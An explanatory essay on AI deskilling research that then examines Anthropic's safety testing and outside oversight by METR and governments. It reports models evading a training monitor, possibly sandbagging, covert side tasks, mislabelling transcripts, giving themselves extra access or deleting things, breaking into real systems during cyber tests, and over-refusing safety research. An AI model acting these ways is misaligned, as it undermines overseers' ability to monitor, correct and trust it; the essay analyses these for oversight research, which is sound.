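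The Polish study is therefore a reason to monitor doctors' detection rates without AI, but it does not establish that AI deskills doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of clinical deskilling.

### Programmers learning a new library

The evidence on never-skilling includes a randomized trial, which makes differences between the groups easier to interpret. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a trial in which 52 programmers did two short tasks using Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once that none of them had used before. All could read instructions and search the web, and half also had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the complete solution on request. They had up to 35 minutes and were told to work as fast as they could. Afterwards they took a quiz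 on Trio without AI.

Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports average scores of 50% for the AI group and 67% for the group without AI. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but this difference could easily be due to chance. However, four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task.

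The gap was largest on questions about debugging (finding out why code fails), probably because people without AI had more practice at it. They typically ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one in the AI group, and some of these errors taught them how Trio works. For instance, Python issues a warning when a programmer starts an operation but forgets to wait for its result. Shen and Tamkin had not planned to compare question types, so this result is weaker evidence than the overall score. If later studies confirm it, it is worrying for companies whose engineers accept AI-written code they do not fully understand.

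Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the AI group and sorted its members by how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time, minutes | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
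| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |

People who asked for explanations did about as well as those without AI. Those who kept asking the assistant to fix their code were the slowest and scored the lowest. But the groups were tiny, and people chose for themselves how to use the assistant. More curious or capable programmers may have asked better questions, and might have scored well anyway. To show that a way of working preserves learning, researchers would have to assign people to it at random.

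The trial lasted about an hour, and the participants had no particular reason to remember Trio afterwards. Programmers who needed the library for their jobs might have paid more attention or caught up later. But Shen and Tamkin expect more autonomous coding tools to have a larger effect, because they leave people even less to do.

Other studies of learning disagree, partly because people use AI in different ways. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people, in which access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, mainly among people who asked for explanations. It also describes trials with 1,222 participants in which assistance lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations, mainly among people who asked for solutions. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative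 AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined ten studies of programming students and found no significant average effect on exam results. In three of those studies, students could use AI in the exam, so the average partly measures assisted performance.

### Better results with less skill

The benefits of AI may outweigh some loss of skill. In the faulty-products example, a reviewer working alone would have to catch 94% of all faults to do as well as the AI and the less skilled reviewer together. In colonoscopy, *Colorectal Cancer* cites a meta-analysis of 28 randomized trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 20% in relative terms and reduced the adenoma miss rate by 55%. The benefit to patients is less certain. In *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, a trial at centers that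 already had high detection rates, the extra adenomas were mostly tiny. According to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, no randomized trial has yet shown that AI-assisted colonoscopy reduces cancers or deaths.

Some skills also stop being useful. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) quotes the surgeon Nabil Chehade, who once worried that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, he says, they no longer need to, because the newer techniques can handle many of those complications.

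This is a good argument for giving up skills that people use to do the work, but not those they use to check it. Surgeons who could no longer open an abdomen still had to recognize a complication. Shen and Tamkin made a similar distinction in their quiz, which tested whether people could read code and find its errors. They left out code writing because an AI or a web search can easily correct syntax mistakes. But the two kinds of skill are not always separate, since programmers seem to learn to find errors partly by writing code that fails.

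### Trials of ways to keep skills

The simplest proposal is regular practice without AI. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend it for doctors, along with separate checks of their performance with and without AI. The Polish study gives some reason for doubt. After AI was introduced, its doctors still did almost half of their colonoscopies without it, but their unaided detection rate fell anyway. However, these were routine procedures, and nobody told the doctors what they had missed. Practice on recorded cases with known answers might work better. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, says in Lenharo (2026), *Is AI ruining our skills?*, that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now".

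Researchers have tested more measures against skill loss on learners. *When AI performs, what remains?* describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students in which unrestricted use of a GPT-4 tutor raised grades in mathematics practice by 48% but lowered results in a later exam without AI by 17%. A version that gave hints instead of answers prevented this loss. However, such restrictions can discourage weaker students, and students can often get the answer from another AI.

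In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), Maier, Schwabe and colleagues let learners choose how much help to get from an AI assistant. In their online experiment, 704 people practiced fractions with an assistant that gave complete answers only on request. Some participants received feedback between exercises on how much help they had asked for and what this meant for their learning. The feedback roughly halved the odds that they would ask for a complete answer, and it improved their results on a later test without AI (odds ratio 1.51). Others earned ten points for a correct answer if they had used no AI or only general guidance, but one point if they had asked for the complete answer. The researchers found no evidence that these rewards helped.

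It is unclear whether such feedback would work for experienced professionals, who have deadlines and may not think of their work as practice. An employer can measure whether their skill is declining by secretly adding known faults to the work they review. The employer would need about 100 such faults in each period to reliably distinguish a catch rate of 60% from one of 40%. As in tests of human raters, the faults should be the kind that the current AI misses.

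## Anthropic's models: testing a model with its own help

Engineers who accept AI-written code they do not fully understand can miss its errors. Sometimes that code runs the tests meant to show whether the AI is safe. In February 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 with a system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks. It disclosed there that it had used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software that tested the model, to analyze the results and to fix problems under time pressure.

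Anthropic itself identified the risk that a *misaligned* model, one with aims its developer did not intend, could influence the tests meant to measure it. The company did not think Opus 4.6 posed a significant risk of this kind, because it considered its standard training unlikely to produce a model that consistently pursues dangerous goals and had found no evidence of such goals in this one. It also warned that as models improve and schedules stay tight, teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

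### Is the reasoning circular?

The second reason is partly circular, because some of the evidence presumably came from tests that the model had helped maintain. How much this matters depends on how far a dangerous model could have interfered with them. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that 1% of models trained this way have dangerous goals and a model without such goals always passes the tests.

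| Chance that the tests expose a dangerous model | Chance that a model that passes is dangerous |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1% |
| 30% | 0.7% |
| 0% | 1% |

If the tests are sound, a pass makes dangerous goals about ten times less likely. If a dangerous model could rig them completely, a pass provides no evidence, and the developer's estimate stays at the initial 1%. Anthropic's conclusion therefore does not fail if the tests are worthless, but it then depends entirely on the first reason.

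That reason rests mostly on experience with earlier models. In its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the successor to Opus 4.6, Anthropic argues that its previous models were too bad at hiding things to have concealed harmful goals through months of heavy use. This is better evidence than a test the model helped run, because it comes from many people using the models for their own purposes. But Anthropic gave it less weight for Mythos Preview, which was a bigger step up in ability than earlier releases. Opus 4.6 had also become better at completing suspicious side tasks without automated monitors noticing.

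A model can also spoil its own test through an honest mistake, which is probably more common than sabotage. It might stop a test from crashing by skipping the cases that crash, and a tired engineer might approve the change. In a test for dangerous abilities, an error that lowers the score makes the model look safer.

An easy partial check is to run an older model with a known score through the new test code after each repair, similar to having a judge grade old work again. If the old model's score changes, the repair changed the test, and somebody should find out which version was wrong. This would not catch a change that affected only the new model. To catch that kind of change, the developer could have people, or another company's model, maintain a separate copy of the most important tests.

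Test scores were also becoming less important. Anthropic could rule out that a model was able to automate an entry-level researcher's job if it scored below certain thresholds, but Opus 4.6 had roughly reached them. The company therefore relied more on impressions and on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom believed that Opus 4.6 could fully do that job with current or near-future tools. Employees' opinions are harder for a model to tamper with than test code, but they are also harder for outsiders to check, and the employees were judging a tool they used every day.

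### More of the checking goes to Claude

Anthropic relied more on its own models over the following months. To test how well its training monitor catches cheating, it asked Mythos Preview to rewrite examples of cheating so that the monitor would miss them. With one attempt, Mythos Preview never got an example below the threshold for a severe issue. With up to 50 attempts and access to the monitor's reasoning, it succeeded with about 40% of the examples. Anthropic considered the second setting unrealistically hard, since it does not train its models against the monitor. The test also depends on Mythos Preview having tried to fool the monitor, and a model whose goals favored weak monitoring would have a reason to fail on purpose so that the monitor looked strong.

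According to the August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a periodic assessment of catastrophic risks, Opus 4.6 and the later Opus 4.8 monitored how employees used Claude models, Opus 4.8 reviewed code changes, and a Mythos model checked whether training tasks might reward seeking power. People looked at about 50 of the most worrying cases a week. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz goes through the 186-page report in detail in *Anthropic Risk Report*. His *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) reports that Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, cites a figure that Claude now "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI development tasks.

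The report includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. According to Mowshowitz, Claude raised the concern that Anthropic's methods might be vulnerable to Goodhart's law. This is mildly encouraging, because a merely sycophantic reviewer would have had little reason to mention it. Mowshowitz also writes that he had found one result about Anthropic's monitoring reassuring until Claude Opus, which was helping him edit, pointed out that it was not.

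A review by Claude still cannot replace one by somebody else, because related models tend to make the same mistakes and, as Lynch and colleagues found, may mislabel transcripts to protect behavior they approve of.

A search for real incidents shows both the appeal and the limits of using Claude as an inspector. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts for such cases. The search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth break-in, from January, by an early version of Opus 4.6. Staff came across these transcripts in August while preparing material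 for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, which were too many for any team of people to read. The new search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. Finding the known cases was a useful check, but with only four, a search that catches half of such incidents would still find them all one time in 16. Planting a few hundred realistic fake incidents among the transcripts would give a much better estimate of what Claude misses.

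### How a test wears out

Training a model on a test spoils the test, because the model may learn to do well only on those particular questions. Anthropic calls this "Goodharting" in its risk update for Mythos Preview. The company says it does not train its models directly on its alignment tests or monitors, and did not build close copies of the tests for training.

A test can also become less informative more gradually, when a developer keeps changing the model until it passes. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of situations of a certain kind, and the developer tests it on 100 of them. The developer tries ten fixes, none of which has any effect. The best-looking fix will probably show only five or six failures by chance, so the developer will think it nearly halved the failure rate. On 100 new situations, the model will still fail about ten times.

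Anthropic's answer is to use three separate sets of material, as researchers in machine learning commonly do:

- *Training data* teach the model to behave better.
- A *tuning test*, which the company calls a "val set", recreates a known fault in a simple form. Developers can run it as often as they like while they compare fixes.
- A *held-out outer layer* consists of monitoring during training, audits of the model's behavior and monitoring of its use. Developers do not train on it or use it to compare fixes.

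When the outer layer reveals a fault, Anthropic looks for the cause, builds a tuning test for it and then writes training data that differ from both the outer layer and the tuning test. For example, its models refused too many requests to help with AI safety research. The company traced this to an imbalance in other training data, which had taught the models to refuse prompts with certain stylistic features. It corrected the imbalance without training on any safety research requests, so those requests remained a fair test of the fix.

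During early use inside Anthropic, Mythos Preview sometimes got around obstacles by giving itself more access or by deleting things. Anthropic added training tasks that penalized this behavior. It made the tasks different from its tests and did not reward finishing them, so that the model would not learn to do the same thing less visibly. The company had noticed the worst of this behavior in real work rather than in its tests, and admits that it did not know how risky the model was when it first let employees use it.

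The three-way split prevents quick spoilage better than slow spoilage. Suppose a model has 50 faults and the outer layer can detect 40 of them. The developer fixes those 40 with good, general repairs and without using test material. The model is now better, and the outer layer correctly finds none of the faults it can detect. But the layer that could detect 80% of the original faults can detect none of the ten that remain, so its clean result gives no information about them.

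Mowshowitz similarly objects that developers who know what they will measure are likely to manage it. Anthropic considers the risk that Mythos Preview was Goodharting its tests to be low. That assessment is plausible for the crude version of Goodharting, in which a model memorizes the right behavior. The best evidence about the slower version would come from new tests by people who had no part in the repairs.

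### Reasoning that the reward could see

Anthropic's models write out their reasoning before they act, and monitors check this text for signs of trouble. Anthropic tries to keep the text away from the code that calculates rewards, because a model rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to leave out whatever lowers its score, making the text less useful as a warning. For Mythos Preview, a technical error exposed the reasoning to this code in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. The affected tasks involved operating a computer through its screen, office work, and some science and engineering problems.

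Anthropic does not know how much the error affected the final model, but considers it plausible that it had some influence on the model's ability to reason without writing things down or to keep secrets. In one test, models try to complete a side task without revealing it. Among runs with long reasoning texts, the success rate rose from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview. But the model solved mathematics problems just as well when researchers replaced its reasoning with a paraphrase, so it was not using a hidden code there.

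Neither result isolates the effect of the error. A more capable model might be better at keeping secrets anyway. Comparing the model with its predecessor does not help much, because the same error affected the training of Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. To measure the effect, Anthropic would need to train two models that differ only in the error. This would be expensive at full size but feasible with smaller models.

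The episode also shows how an assessment can be wrong for reasons the assessors do not examine. Anthropic's February *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 claimed that there was little significant risk from contaminated tests or Goodhart's law. In April, the company disclosed that Opus 4.6 had been trained with the faulty code. This removes some of the support for the February conclusion but does not make it false.

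### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic had rated the risk from misalignment "very low" for Mythos Preview, though higher than for earlier models. In August it raised the rating to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. The assessment covered models that existed on July 15, including Model 2. That model was somewhat more capable than the company's best released model, and the company planned to use it only internally.

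The August assessment divides misalignment into kinds, such as known faults and unknown faults that appear only in certain situations. For each kind,

risk = chance that it occurs × harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

The first factor depends heavily on Anthropic's tests and the third on its monitoring. Both depend on the claim that the models are bad at acting covertly, and Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one did. Most of the evidence for this claim comes from tests, and a model that was good at acting covertly might also act covertly in a test.

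Anthropic wrote that its arguments probably still supported "very low" and that it chose "low" because its uncertainty had grown. Mowshowitz disagrees because one part of the total, the risk that somebody deliberately makes a model misaligned, was itself rated "low", and a total cannot be smaller than one of its parts. He also points out that the ratings have no strict definition. In June the company had corrected a summary in the system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 from "low" to "very low" to match the main text, according to its changelog (Anthropic, 2026). Without numbers, it is hard to tell how much difference such a change makes.

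In October, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reviewed this part of the assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because they thought the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

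Agreement for this reason does not last long. If a model is judged safe only because it is not capable enough to be dangerous, that verdict becomes less relevant with each improvement, whereas if it is safe because its safeguards work, the next model may be safe too.

METR had reached a similarly mixed conclusion before. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic's February conclusion that the risk from automating research was very low, but found that the company had not adequately supported it. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again accepted that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, but this time added that the models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

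That threshold had changed since February, when it was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher. By August it was a doubling of the pace of AI progress because of automation, which Anthropic thought its models had not quite reached. A developer may have good reason to replace a standard that measures the wrong thing, but if it does so just as models approach the old standard, outsiders can't tell whether the models are still safe or the developer has become more lenient. Mowshowitz expects developers to revise a threshold whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. Reporting results against both the old and new thresholds for a year or so would make such a change easier to judge.

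### What outside testers depend on

METR can correct Anthropic only as far as Anthropic lets it. In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks but had too few hard tasks to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. It relied partly on information from Anthropic to conclude that the model was roughly in line with the trend. For Mythos 5.1, METR relied mainly on the company's own scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. For Opus 5.5, METR ran five tasks of its own. By November it had much better access, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes.

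| METR's work in 2026 | Access | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1, September | Company data, ten business days with the model | Could review and edit |
| Opus 5.5, September | Ten business days with the model | Could review and edit |
| Review of misalignment risk, October | The company's internal report only | Could veto or redact, but redacted nothing |
| Assessment of research speed, November | Extensive non-public data | Could redact non-public information |

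Unlike rating agencies, which depended on issuers for their fees, METR worked on the two September evaluations without pay. But it still depended on Anthropic for access, information and time, and a tester that expects to be invited back has some reason to soften its criticism.

In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. According to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had begun giving six METR staff members nearly the same access as its own risk team, along with equipment and workspace. Anthropic has no veto over the risk analysis that the METR staff publish.

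Anthropic can keep outside evaluators from publishing their reasons. In the November assessment, METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Anthropic allowed METR to disclose the redactions, so readers know that evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's interpretation of it. METR says much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in more than one way.

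Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too small, Anthropic can revoke its authority at any time, and the two are too close socially. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks, but those supervisors are backed by a government.

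Gyges is right that METR cannot force Anthropic to do anything. But METR's record so far suggests that it is not too close to the company to criticize it, since it has repeatedly told Anthropic that the company's evidence was inadequate. Most of that record, however, comes from before METR's staff began working inside Anthropic. Boeing's representatives and the FAA also worked side by side for years. METR could check whether its own outlook is shifting by having colleagues who have no contact with Anthropic review some of the same evidence, then comparing the verdicts.

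Government testers are more independent, and they sometimes find problems that a company's own tests miss. The UK AI Security Institute reported in August that Mythos 5 had gone beyond the limits of a cybersecurity test and affected real people and organizations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that this happened in nine of 43 runs. The institute published its findings more than two months before Anthropic published this analysis.

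In the United States, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation helped test Opus 4.6 for biological and cyber risks. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the framework amounts to a licensing system in practice, because the government also used export controls that month to make Anthropic withdraw two models for several weeks. As of early November, according to The Information, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Unlike METR, a government can insist on access, but outsiders cannot judge the quality of its tests while its methods are secret.

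### OpenAI's experience

The problems Anthropic disclosed do not seem to be unusual. Anthropic began searching its transcripts for break-ins on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, according to a letter to Anthropic from the office of Rep. Casar in the US Congress. Casar's office doubts that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Mowshowitz writes that the failures at OpenAI led up to a hack of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and also accidentally corrupted OpenAI's training pipeline. If so, something close to the risk that Anthropic described in February happened at another company, without any model planning it.

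Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that in October METR tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor AI agents inside the company and found several new vulnerabilities. A METR staff member had also found weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring. Both companies had agreed to this testing, and both took part with Google and Meta in an earlier pilot, which METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes. A developer that lets nobody test its monitoring will have no such flaws to report, so the number of published flaws is a poor guide to which company is safest.

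### Random checks and secret tests

If a model or its developer can predict what a tester will check, good results may provide little evidence about anything the tester doesn't check. Mowshowitz proposes that every output should have some small random chance of inspection, however harmless it looks. If the chance is 1%, a model that misbehaves 300 times has a 95% chance of being inspected at least once while doing so. If the inspector recognizes only half of the misbehavior it sees, the chance of catching the model falls to 78%. Random inspection at this rate is therefore likely to catch repeated misbehavior, even with a mediocre inspector, but it would miss a single harmful act at least 99 times out of 100.

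Mowshowitz also wants some of the content to be unknown in advance. Anthropic's August assessment considers eight ways a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe and explains why each is unlikely. He objects that this is weak evidence about unexpected dangers, because the company knew the list when it designed its defenses. The evidence would be stronger if the eight had been a held-out test that nobody had specifically prepared for.

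An outside tester could combine the two ideas by writing 1,000 secret scenarios and drawing 200 at random for each new release. Suppose a model fails 10% of the full set. After each test, the tester shows the developer the scenarios it used, because the developer needs to know what went wrong. If the developer fixes only those cases and the tester draws from the full set again, the measured failure rate will fall to 8%, even though the model is no better at new scenarios. The tester therefore has to retire each scenario after use, and will run out after five releases. Writing new ones is a large part of the cost of keeping the test informative.

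Test questions are also hard to keep secret when testers reach the model through the developer's servers, because the developer can record them. A contract can forbid the developer from using the questions, or the tester can run the model on separate machines. Even a secret, random test fails if the model can detect that it is being tested and behaves better as a result. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures both whether a model sabotages safety research and whether it can distinguish a simulation from real use, in simulations where it works as a research assistant at an AI company. As models get better at detecting simulations, a lack of sabotage in them becomes weaker evidence of how the models behave in real use.
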